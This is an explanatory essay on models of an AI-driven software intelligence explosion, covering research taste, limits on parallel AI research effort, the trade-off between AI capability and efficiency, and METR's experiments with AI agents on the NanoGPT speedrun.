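A company whose research taste doubles gets the same progress from half as many experiments, without more coders or chips. Better taste therefore adds no people who could get in each other's way. In the equations, taste (T) is outside both the square root that gives coding labour diminishing returns and the formula that limits experiments.

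A simulation that Lifland wrote in 2024 shows one way this could work. It contains a pool of possible experiments that differ in value and duration. A team with a taste of T looks at T experiments chosen at random and runs the best one. Every team can run up to three experiments at once, but a team with better taste runs better ones on average.

In a process like this, the value of taste depends on how unequal the experiments are. If they all take equally long and their values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, even perfect selection yields only twice as much as choosing at random. If the values instead follow an exponential distribution, in which good experiments are rarer but their value has no maximum, the best of a thousand is worth about 7.5 times the average. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that experiment selection alone could eventually improve at least a thousandfold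 beyond the best humans. In a simple selection process, this would require either a few experiments worth vastly more than the rest or better researchers who think of experiments that nobody else would have put in the pool.

Taste and numbers are also harder to separate in practice than in the equations. In interviews reported by Forethought, some researchers thought abundant AI labour could make every experiment as informative and efficient as today's best ones, while others expected only a small effect. A thousand AI workers could check an experiment's design, watch it run and stop it early if it failed. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated separate gains in taste from having more researchers (2 to 8 times) and from having better ones (1.5 to 5 times). Together with their other factors, these estimates implied that AI would speed up software progress 417-fold, which they thought was too high.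 They used 25-fold instead, based on their other two methods.

Any gain in taste from adding more reviewers should be subject to crowding, since a thousand reviewers will notice many of the same faults. The AI Futures Model avoids this complication by making AI taste depend only on effective compute.

### When better taste is enough to keep progress accelerating

Once AI does all the research, its taste can improve the software that produces the next system's taste. The AI Futures Project calls the resulting acceleration a taste-only singularity if it happens without extra computing power or better coding. Under those conditions, the feedback loop has the same form as the earlier one for training efficiency, so progress accelerates if m is greater than β. At the default values, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so progress slows down, and each doubling of software takes about 5% longer than the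 last. Taste doubles once in about four doublings of software, so each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1), or 1.2 times, as long as the one before.

The default values are not far from the threshold at which progress would accelerate. With the other values fixed, progress would accelerate if the 99.9th-percentile researcher had a taste above 5.3 instead of 3.70, or if AI taste rose by more than 1.7 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute instead of 1.35. The evidence doesn't rule out either value, because the first estimate comes from a survey of eight people and the second from performance on exams and games, which is too indirect a measure.

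With Lifland's parameters, 38% of simulations have a taste-only singularity. In 17%, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the last. A ratio of about 0.7 was typical in Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier forecast. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change between the two forecasts to a lower estimate of how quickly AI taste improves.

Progress can still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because the full model also includes growth in computing power and some continued benefit from coding. The simulations give a 26% chance that AI goes from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance that it does so in less than three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production and because he expects companies with abundant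 labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments.

### Leaders, colleagues and experience

One reader of the model objected to averaging taste across the staff because the best researchers at a company often decide what everyone else works on, so their taste affects far more experiments than their own. When taste is averaged, the top 0.3% of researchers contribute only about 1% of the company's taste.

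The modellers replied that they had intended to replace the average with another formula but ran out of time. A more faithful version would need to track how much computing power each person or AI system controls, which they thought would be complicated.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier estimate supports the objection. They put the gain from replacing the actual staff with top researchers at 2.5 times, which implies that the actual staff is already 2.5 times as productive as an all-median one. If the same reasoning applies to taste alone, the actual staff has a taste of about 1.8 using the survey's 3.25, or 1.9 using the model's 3.70, whereas simple averaging gives only 1.09. An AI system with the taste of the best human would then improve the company's taste by a factor of about 1.9 instead of 3.4.

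Correcting this would lower the speed-up from AI systems that are about as good as the best humans. It would not change the condition for a taste-only singularity, because by then AI supplies all the taste.

The averaging formula also assumes that humans and AI systems do not improve each other's judgement. Under the formula, an AI system with worse taste than a researcher adds nothing to that researcher's choices, although in practice it might notice mistakes that the researcher would miss. The modellers acknowledged that they leave this effect out. If it is important, AI could improve research decisions well before its own taste reaches the human median.

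However, copies of one AI system may all miss the same mistakes. In their earlier forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the lack of diversity among copies could cut research speed to between roughly 25% and 95% of what it would otherwise be. The taste formula has no such reduction, so a thousand copies of one excellent researcher count the same as a thousand different researchers of equal quality.

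Another reader argued that researchers learn which experiments are promising by seeing the results of earlier ones, so taste is not a general ability. On this view, part of what they learn becomes outdated as the field moves on. Reading every textbook would give an AI system a good start, but it would need a continuing supply of experiments to keep its taste up to date. The shortage of computing power that limits coding would then limit taste as well.

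AI systems have one advantage in developing research taste: a company can train every future copy on the results of every experiment, while a human researcher learns mostly from a few projects. The size of this advantage depends on how much a system learns from each result and how well those lessons carry over to larger models. The AI Futures Model has no separate parameter for either factor.

### Beyond the best human

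The scale is most speculative above the human range, which the modellers' survey evidence does not cover. The reader who criticised the averaging also doubted that someone nine standard deviations above the median would have research ideas 50 times as good (3.70^(9/3) is about 50). The modellers replied that the full model limits taste, so taste grows more slowly than exponentially, and that the exponential formula is a good approximation around the human range.

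The model includes a milestone called the Superintelligent AI Researcher, a system that is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median. If the best human is at the 99.9th percentile, the milestone is 9.3 standard deviations above the median, a level that about one researcher in 10^20 would reach. The formula gives such a system about 14 times the research taste of the best human.

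Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that taste can rise this far above the human level partly from the shape of the human distribution. They see no sharp fall in returns near the top and think it would be a coincidence if the best living researcher were at the limit. They speculate that the best researcher from a thousand or a million Earths would have about ten times the taste of today's best. But if today's best is one in a thousand, the best from a million Earths would be one in a billion, or six standard deviations above the median. On the model's scale, that person's taste would be only 3.4 times that of today's best. So either the human distribution has more extreme values at the top than a lognormal one, or the tenfold estimate is too high.

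They also argue that human minds are a small part of the range of possible minds, so AI need not stop at the best level a larger human population would reach. This is a reason to expect some room above the human range, but it gives no estimate of how much better research gets with each further standard deviation.

Some forecasts of very fast research do not depend on superhuman taste. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published one from a simplified version of the AI Futures Model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. In most simulations, research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 if computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates. Doubts about superhuman taste therefore weaken forecasts of superintelligence within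 months of full automation more than forecasts of very powerful AI in the 2030s.

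## Do the returns to parallel effort stay constant as workers multiply?

Most of the models described so far use the same λ for a workforce of any size, so they put no limit on how fast research can go, as Ho and Whitfill objected. If software doubles every three months and p is 0.3, making it double in ten minutes would take about 50 trillion times the original workforce, far more than anyone forecasts. A constant exponent must therefore become inaccurate at some workforce size, but it might still be accurate for a workforce 10,000 times as large as the original.

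Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks the returns to parallel research effort could stop being constant early enough to matter. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts making goods with finding ideas. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least double output by repeating the same process, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because one copy of a discovery is enough. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have people do them at the same time, and combine the results.

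### The scarcer of two inputs

Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". His examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a production line at once, and Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of several AI agents. In his model, effective research input is either the raw input or the parallelization technology, whichever is scarcer.

With computing power for experiments fixed, one way to write this in the notation used here is

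pace = constant × min(L, P)^p × S^(−β)

P is the largest workforce that existing tools can coordinate. Suppose a company's workforce becomes 10,000 times as large and the exponent p is 0.3. Under the ordinary formula, progress becomes about 16 times as fast. If P is only 100 times the original workforce, progress becomes about 4 times as fast, and the researchers beyond P contribute nothing.

Better tools can raise the limit, so the long-run result depends on how quickly they improve. A simple assumption is that P doubles θ times whenever software doubles. The number of AI workers, as before, doubles once. When P is the scarcer input,

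pace = constant × S^(pθ−β)

and progress accelerates only if θ is greater than β/p, which is 1/r. Trammell's three cases then correspond to three ranges of θ:

- If θ is at least 1, the tools keep up with the workforce and the explosion is unchanged.
- If θ is between 1/r and 1, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If θ equals 1/r, automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress does not keep accelerating.

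If θ is below 1/r, progress slows. The table uses a fairly optimistic p of 0.6 and β of 0.3, so r is 2. Software doubled every 90 days before full automation, and the first doubling afterwards takes 30 days. The tools can coordinate exactly the workforce that exists at that point.

| θ | Result | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | explosion unchanged | 30 days | 13 days | 4.6 days | 140 days |
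| 0.75 | slower explosion | 30 days | 20 days | 12 days | 196 days |
| 0.5 | steady growth | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 300 days |
| 0.25 | slowdown | 30 days | 45 days | 76 days | 501 days |

In the third row, automation triples the growth rate and then has no further effect. In the first two rows, the model without a ceiling on software quality reaches infinity after 160 and 304 days, respectively.

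With Forethought's median r of 1.2, 1/r is 0.83, which leaves a much narrower range in which the explosion would be slower but still happen. If tools doubled only 0.8 times for each doubling of the workforce, progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Limits on parallel work therefore matter most to forecasts in which r is only slightly above 1.

Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the tighter constraint. If he is right, θ cannot be estimated from past data, and historical estimates of r would describe a period when P hardly mattered. An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

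Until AI can do every research task, the tasks left to humans also limit the value of extra AI workers. If AI can do a share f of the tasks, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows that even an unlimited supply of AI labour cannot raise research capacity above

human labour / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ, which is below 1, measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. The AI Futures Model's exponent for coding tasks corresponds to a σ of 1/3, which gives the same factor of 32 as before when f is 90%, and a factor of 1,000 when f is 99%. Full automation removes this limit but not Trammell's.

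Cunningham, Trammell and colleagues allow all the exponents in their models to change over time. They treat the condition for acceleration as applying only at a given moment, because a feedback loop strong enough to accelerate progress now may weaken when some input becomes scarce.

### Experiments that must wait for each other

Trammell gives two reasons to expect a limit. The first is that some experiments cannot start until others have finished. A company could not get enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. A model with 10 trillion parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each parameter is a single bit. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better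 after seeing earlier results.

Individual experiments also take time, because many of the computations in a training run depend on earlier ones. More chips allow more runs in parallel, but shortening each run takes technical advances, such as faster chips.

Suppose an advance requires six training runs of a week each, and the result of each run determines the design of the next. If each run has ten possible outcomes, a company could save time by starting the first run together with all ten possible versions of the second. Running these 11 experiments at once would halve the time from six weeks to three. Finishing in two weeks would take 111 at once, and finishing in one week would take 111,111. Doubling the speed therefore takes 11 times as many simultaneous experiments, and tripling it from there takes about 10,000 times as many again. The implied exponent, λ, falls from about 0.29 for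 the doubling to 0.12 for the tripling, so a λ measured on small teams would overstate how much very large teams can speed up research.

Real researchers would do better, because they can skip unlikely outcomes and learn something from smaller, shorter runs. The example also assumes that extra workers come with extra chips. If computing power is fixed, the workers could not test all their guesses.

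### Copies are easy to brief but think alike

The second limit is how well researchers can coordinate their thinking. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from one another's results, spread out over the promising directions and combine what they find.

AI systems have large advantages in parallel work. New copies can start with the same knowledge and context, and can share code and experiment records, without years of training. Trammell expects that moving from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time increase in the number who can work together productively.

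Such a jump could postpone the limit for a long time. Suppose that at full automation, the tools could coordinate 1,000 times as many AI researchers as the company can run, and that θ is 0.5. The workforce would then reach the tools' limit after 20 doublings of software. Forethought's median estimate is that the ceiling on software quality is 44 doublings away, so nearly half of the possible doublings would happen before coordination became a constraint. If the tools could coordinate only 30 times as many researchers as the company can run, the workforce would reach the limit after about 10 doublings.

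But copies with the same knowledge also tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies are currently much more alike than people are, but he thinks developers should eventually be able to build AI teams that think in more varied ways than human teams, by training copies differently and letting them learn from different experiences.

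*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) gives examples of the resulting duplication. Several AI workers tried in parallel to improve a program for reading XML, a common data format. In one run, a supervising agent proposed three different tasks, but the experimenters withheld the assignments. All three workers wrote code to decode the same kind of special characters, and none improved the starting score. Later in that run, two workers submitted files that differed only in the name of one label. The other two runs without assignments had similar overlap. These cases come from the logs of three runs, so they do not show how much duplication to expect in general, but they suggest that even a team of three can waste most of its work if nobody divides it.

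Better organisation can recover some of the loss. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares ways of organising AI agents that try to make programs for graphics chips run faster. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced programs that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those of agents working independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% less time than those of agents that shared experience but had no special roles. Both ranges cover the same seven combinations of task and AI model, so in at least one combination, sharing without roles produced a program at least 9% slower than no sharing. *AReaL-RSI* warns that indiscriminate sharing can make agents settle on one approach too early.

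In Trammell's terms, assignments and specialised roles are parallelization technology. Comparing team structures shows that this technology exists and can be improved, but estimating λ or θ requires varying the number of agents.

### When two wrong assumptions cancel

Davidson agrees that adding literal copies cannot keep helping at the same rate forever. He defends the constant exponent on the grounds that most of the "workers" in his model are a way of counting greater capability. The model assumes that some number of ordinary researchers can replace a more capable one, and that adding ordinary researchers never stops helping. He considers both assumptions unrealistic but hopes that they roughly cancel out.

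They can cancel because the model converts speed into workers and then back into speed. In the earlier example, it counts a 1.5-fold speed-up from greater capability as three times as many workers, then uses the constant exponent to convert them back to a 1.5-fold speed-up. As long as each further step in capability helps as much as the last, the final speed is correct, even if no number of ordinary researchers could have matched the combined gain from several steps.

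The model makes no such conversion when it adds actual copies, so the error from assuming that copies help without limit goes uncorrected. The size of this error depends on how many of the counted workers are actual copies.

Combining Greenblatt's breakdown of a millionfold increase in effective compute with Forethought's conversion gives roughly a trillionfold increase in counted workers: a factor of about 1,000 from copies, 10 from faster thinking and 100 million from better thinking. Before allowing for growing difficulty, that increase makes research about 4,000 times as fast when p is 0.3. If the extra copies contributed nothing, research would still be about 500 times as fast, which is a large reduction but leaves much of the forecast intact.

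The condition for acceleration is more sensitive. Copies account for 3 of the 12 factors of ten, so if they stopped helping, the feedback from better software would lose a quarter of its strength. An r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, and progress would slow. A forecaster who started with an r above 1.33 would still predict acceleration.

Capability gains make Trammell's condition easier to meet. If every added worker were a copy, an r of 1.2 would require parallelization technology to double at least five times for every six doublings of the workforce. With Greenblatt's breakdown, it would be enough for the technology to double twice for every six doublings of the number of copies. The second figure relies on guesses about how the gain is split among capability, speed and copies, but it shows how much the two arguments depend on the same quantity.

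Davidson's defence fails when a company uses better software mainly to run existing systems with less compute, because then nearly all the added workers are copies. It also does not cover the initial jump in workforce size at full automation. In Forethought's standard case, though, the 30-fold increase in copies contributes only a factor of 2.8 to a 15-fold speed-up, and faster thinking accounts for the rest.

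Capability itself may also bring diminishing returns. In the earlier example, ten equal steps made research 58 times as fast. If each step adds only 90% as many doublings of speed as the one before, the ten steps make research 14 times as fast. Davidson has some sympathy for the opposite view, that returns could be higher above the human range because a system smarter than any before it would find ideas that nobody else could reach. But even a brilliant researcher has to wait for experiments to finish, and greater capability shortens that wait only if it lets researchers learn the same thing from fewer or shorter experiments.

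### What the NanoGPT runs measured

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 over 82 records. In April 2026, METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents.

In a study that July, METR (2026) compared what people and AI agents achieve there for the same money. Two leading contributors described how long six of their improvements had taken, and an AI model estimated the human time behind all the contributions, including those six. Both methods suggested that reducing the training time by 1% took very roughly 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. This cost stayed about the same as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which implies a β near zero over that range.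 METR doubts that the cost would stay constant for much longer. Its formula also sets λ to 1, so if fewer people were working at once in later months, less crowding could have hidden the fact that improvements were getting harder to find.

METR then ran one agent on each of six AI models. The agents started from the 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and experiments combined, and had 32 chips to run several experiments at once. METR retested the results to remove gains due to chance. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 reduced the training time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

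METR calculated that, at $2,500 per 1%, Opus 4.8 was better value than human labour up to a budget of about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 up to about $2,300. The Decoder, reporting on the study, noted that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which might do better.

For the newer models in the study, gains rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of spending, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 brought about as much improvement as going from $5,000 to $10,000. Returns diminished steeply, but the gains came from single agents working for longer, so this is not evidence of crowding.

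METR's explanation is that each agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly by adjusting a few settings, and the contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". This would also explain why a company that gets a good result from an agent for $1,000 cannot double the gain by running the agent twice. The second run would look for the same improvements and find few new ones, even if it started after the first had finished.

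The law of motion shows why the spending curve cannot reveal λ. Let x be the amount of research effort at any one time, constant throughout a run, and let software start at 1. After time t,

S^β = 1 + β · a · x^λ · t

METR's curves follow one agent as t increases. How much a curve bends shows how quickly that agent runs out of improvements. The effect of parallel effort is contained in a · x^λ, which is constant throughout the run, so any value of λ fits with a suitable value of a.

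METR came closest to varying parallel effort when it let agents run several experiments at once instead of using a single eight-chip machine. These agents spent money on their own inference about twice as fast because they waited less. METR's impression was that they also tried slightly more ambitious experiments, but it did not report how much faster they made progress.

### Varying the number of agents

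Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could see when extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that point moves. He says hardly anyone has studied this limit.

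Researchers could use the same runs to separate λ from β by comparing how long each group takes to reach the same training time. Every group has made the same amount of progress at that point, so β affects them all equally and cancels out. Doubling the number of agents should cut the time needed to 66% of its previous value if λ is 0.6, or to 76% if λ is 0.4. Every further doubling would save the same proportion of time if λ is constant, but the savings would stop at some group size if there is a limit like Trammell's.

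What the experiment measures would depend on how the experimenters allocate chips. If the number of chips grows in proportion to the number of agents, the result is an estimate of λ for the whole research input. If every group gets the same number of chips, whatever its size, the result is closer to p.

Measuring the returns to parallel effort also requires knowing whether agents benefit from one another's work. *GitSwarm* (2026), which describes AI agents that build on a shared store of code and results, notes that steady improvement does not show how much of the gain came from earlier agents' discoveries. One way to find out is to compare two groups of equal size, one in which agents can see each other's results and one in which they cannot.

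METR's experience suggests two further difficulties. First, a larger group makes more attempts, so it is more likely to produce a result that looks good by chance, which would make λ look too high unless the result were retested. Second, it is hard to choose which record to start from. An older record leaves more improvements to find, but when METR started from one, it found signs that some models already knew about later records. A recent record avoids that problem, but the whole gain may be only 1% or 2%, too little to distinguish values of λ without many repetitions.

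Even a precise result would reflect the difficulty of coordination more than the time spent waiting for experiments, because a NanoGPT training run takes less than two minutes and agents can complete hundreds in sequence each day. The λ measured on NanoGPT could be much too high for research that depends on training runs lasting weeks.

Trammell's accompanying paper suggests studying the history of the speedrun as well. Different people could have found past improvements at the same time if those improvements work independently, but researchers probably had to find them in order if one helps only after another is in place. Researchers could test this by adding later changes to older versions of the code, one at a time and in combination, and measuring which still reduce the training time.

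## Can any number of weaker researchers replace a better one?

Forethought's forecasts count better thinking as extra "workers", and these make up most of the total. This assumes that enough ordinary researchers could match a better one. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper doubted this, arguing that a few months into a software intelligence explosion, the best AI researchers might achieve things in a month that no number of humans could achieve in the same time.

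The reader imagined a person who had memorised and understood the whole internet. This person would approach open problems from a new direction, and might easily make many discoveries that had been nearly impossible for everyone before. Past data on how quickly ideas get harder to find would then poorly predict the results of that person's first year of work. This could happen several times, since each new AI system might be the most intelligent researcher so far.

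Davidson agreed that greater ability would probably drive most of the progress. He replied that the model, as described earlier, converts only a small step in ability into a number of workers, then chains such steps together. It can therefore be right about a genius whom no number of weaker researchers could match, provided that the later steps help as much as the first. If the reader is right, the later steps should help more. Davidson suggested looking for this effect among the very best humans and guessed that it exists, though the AI Futures Project's small survey found no clear sign of it.

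Chaining also assumes that the trade-off between ability and numbers stays fixed. If a step up in ability has the same effect as tripling the number of workers today, it must still have the same effect as tripling them when the company runs a thousand times as many copies.

### Tasks that some researchers cannot do

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, dropped this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). He points out that the standard law of motion implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, which he finds implausible.

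His model divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks, f, that AI can do. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. The company has a fixed number of human researchers, H, and a fixed stock of chips for running AI researchers. Better efficiency lets the same chips supply more AI labour, N, measured in equivalents of one human researcher. This labour contributes nothing directly to the tasks that AI cannot do, however large N becomes.

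The tasks are complements, so extra work on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another. The elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and the company divides its labour as well as possible, the formula is simple:

research capacity = 1 / [f²/N + (1 − f)²/H]

This applies as long as each automated task gets at least as much labour as each human-only task. Beyond that point, humans start helping with the automated tasks, and capacity is just H + N. For a company with 1,000 human researchers, the model gives these capacities:

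| AI labour (N) | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 3,600 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 99,000 | 3,960 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| 999,000 | 3,996 | 92,500 | 925,000 |
| unlimited | 4,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |

Each column shows what happens when only efficiency improves. If AI can do half the tasks, raising AI labour from 9,000 to 999,000 adds just 11% to capacity, because the same 1,000 people still have to do the other half. When some activities become very productive, the ones that don't improve determine the overall pace, which economists call the Baumol effect.

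Each row shows the effect of improving only capability. With 9,000 units of AI labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks and the company still has the equivalent of only 10,000 researchers.

In this model, a given gain in ability is therefore not always equivalent to the same increase in numbers. The step from 90% to 99% adds no capacity for a company with 9,000 units of AI labour, but it multiplies capacity by ten for one with 999,000. For this reason, Davidson's chain of equal steps could fail if ability and the supply of AI labour grow at different rates.

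### The two conditions

To see when progress keeps accelerating, Tadepalli puts research capacity into the law of motion as the research input. He assumes that each doubling of software, S, doubles efficiency η times and halves the human-only share of tasks μ times:

N = constant × S^η

1 − f = S^(−μ)

If capability improves quickly enough, AI labour is what limits research. Capacity then grows in step with N, and

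pace = constant × S^(λη − β)

If efficiency improves quickly enough, the human-only tasks are the limit. Capacity then approaches the ceiling given earlier, H / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ)), and

pace = constant × S^(λμ/(1−σ) − β)

In the long run the slower kind of improvement decides, so a self-sustaining acceleration requires both exponents to be positive:

efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

capability returns = λμ / [(1 − σ)β] > 1

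Efficiency returns have the same form as r in the earlier models, but without the adjustment for experiments. Data cannot determine η, μ and β separately, because the level of software has no natural unit. During steady growth, however, both returns equal ratios of growth rates that researchers can estimate. Efficiency returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Capability returns equal the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, divided by the product of (1 − σ) and the growth rate of research input.

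A company that does not meet one condition could still see a large temporary acceleration. In the table, the capacity of a company with 999,000 units of AI labour grows about 230-fold when AI goes from doing half the tasks to doing 99%. If λ is 0.6, the company's progress becomes 26 times as fast, even if capability then stops improving.

### From growth rates to returns

For efficiency, Tadepalli averages four estimates, expressed as continuous annual rates. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That rate is 1.17, or about 3.2-fold a year. The other half is split equally between three estimates based on training: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for image recognition, and 0.09 for language-model improvements that help equally at every scale. The average is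 0.92. Research input, measured by staff at leading AI companies, grew at 0.86, which gives

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of research input has therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep progress going. Leaving out the 0.09 estimate would raise the ratio of efficiency doublings to input doublings to about 1.26. The choice of which people to count could change the ratio much more. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, and using that figure would raise the ratio above 4.

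Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with 50% probability. For simplicity, he assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He weights each task by the hours people spend on it, so the share of tasks that AI can do is the share of working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon.

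The conversion also requires knowing how working hours are spread over short and long tasks. In METR's collection, the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls roughly as T^(−1.31) once T exceeds four hours. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or 60%, of the remaining human work. Tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of the hours, so by this formula humans would still do 30% of the hours at an eight-hour horizon and 12% at a 16-hour horizon. The actual share of hours in tasks longer than eight hours is 37%, so the fit is only approximate.

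From 2023, the horizon doubled every 131 days, a continuous rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power, which a software intelligence explosion would not have. The human-only share then shrinks at 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or about 1.16 a year. With σ at 0.61, the value used in *GATE*, capability returns are

1.16 / [(1 − 0.61) × 0.86] ≈ 3.45

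This looks well above 1, but two of the inputs are little more than guesses. The exponent of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. Fitting all tasks longer than one hour gives 0.52. Nobody has estimated σ for human and AI researchers, and it could be as low as zero. Changing only the exponent to 0.52 or only σ to zero leaves capability returns at about 1.4, but changing both reduces them to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks, so horizons may overstate how much of research AI can do.

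### Why 49% is not a forecast

Tadepalli drew each input at random from a range of plausible values, 200,000 times, and recorded how often each condition held.

| | Baseline | Median draw | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

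The median for capability is well below the baseline because the ranges for σ and for the task-length exponent are centred on less favourable values than the baseline uses.

Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. He chose the ranges to span the published evidence, and wider or differently centred ranges would change the share even if nothing new were learned about AI. He also thinks the data could not support a precise probability even if the model were exactly right, because they are noisy and come from past rather than current AI development.

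He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because efficiency has the lower returns of the two in 80% of draws. Both conditions hold in none of the fifth of draws where efficiency grows slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it grows fastest.

### What the task model leaves out

In the model, quantity can no longer replace quality across research as a whole, but it still can within each task. An AI system that does a task outstandingly well counts the same as one that does it adequately and cheaply. Tadepalli acknowledges this and considers it easier to accept for a single task. But choosing which direction to pursue is also a task, and probably the one where people like Radford matter most. Once AI can do that task adequately, enough cheap AI labour can replace excellent judgement in the model, so the original objection still applies.

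The model therefore represents superhuman research taste only as higher efficiency. The efficiency data may miss it, because they measure how efficiently AI reaches a fixed score, not the value of doing better than any earlier system could with any amount of resources. Since efficiency returns are so close to 1, even a modest gain of this kind could change the result.

Under the formula for capability, AI also can never do all the tasks. This matters less for the result than one might expect, because if AI could do every task, the capability condition would disappear and the efficiency condition, which holds in 56% of draws, would be enough. Still, Tadepalli considers the model unsuited to a world of fully automated research, and some forecasters expect research to be almost fully automated within a few years.

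Omitting computing power for experiments is a more serious problem. Ho and Whitfill's correction for it lowers efficiency returns to about 0.27 and capability returns to about 0.86. Both conditions then fail at the baseline, though the correction may be too large.

### Apples out of reach

Another model gives a flat no to the question of whether numbers can replace ability. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A human can reach every apple, but a robot can reach only those below a certain height. Capability is that height. If h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

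apples left = h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are spending on humans and robots, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples per unit of spending. Spending on robots appears only in the first term.

Suppose the robot can reach half the apples and picks five times as fast as a human for the same money (h = 0.5, r_H = 1, r_A = 5). The table compares spending the whole budget on one or the other:

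| Budget | Apples picked by robots alone | By humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% | 18% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 63% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 86% |

Robots are better value at first, but doubling spending on them from 1 to 2 adds almost nothing. The best plan is to spend the first 0.28 on robots and the rest on humans. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that one agent can be as good as one human even though two agents are not as good as two humans. In the law of motion, the exponent on human effort stays constant, while the exponent on AI effort falls as agents use up the gains they can reach.

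The improvements recorded in the NanoGPT speedrun vary widely in size. Muon, a training method that people developed through original research, cut the training time by 21%. One of the improvements credited to AI cut it by about 1.2% by replacing slow code with faster library functions, and another cut it by about 0.9% by combining two operations on the graphics chip. In a separate project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to the training of a small model in two days. About 20 of them helped, for a total improvement of 11%, though Karpathy did not consider them novel research.

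METR's July experiment on the speedrun, described earlier, fits the same pattern of early gains followed by a plateau. Its agents were better value than people only on budgets that were tiny compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort on the whole contest, as The Decoder reported. But an agent that works alone for five days may also stall because it keeps returning to its own ideas. Giving the same problem to several agents with different training would help show whether they stall because they share a limit on ability or because a single agent's ideas lack variety.

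In the apple-picking model, each new generation of AI brings a burst of progress, which stalls once that generation has found the improvements within its reach. Progress sustains itself if those improvements make the next generation's reach grow by more than the last generation's did. If extending the reach by 1% exposes 1.5% more improvements, and each 1% of improvements extends the next generation's reach by 0.8%, then each extension is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as large as the last. The outcome depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the current reach, which nobody can observe in advance.

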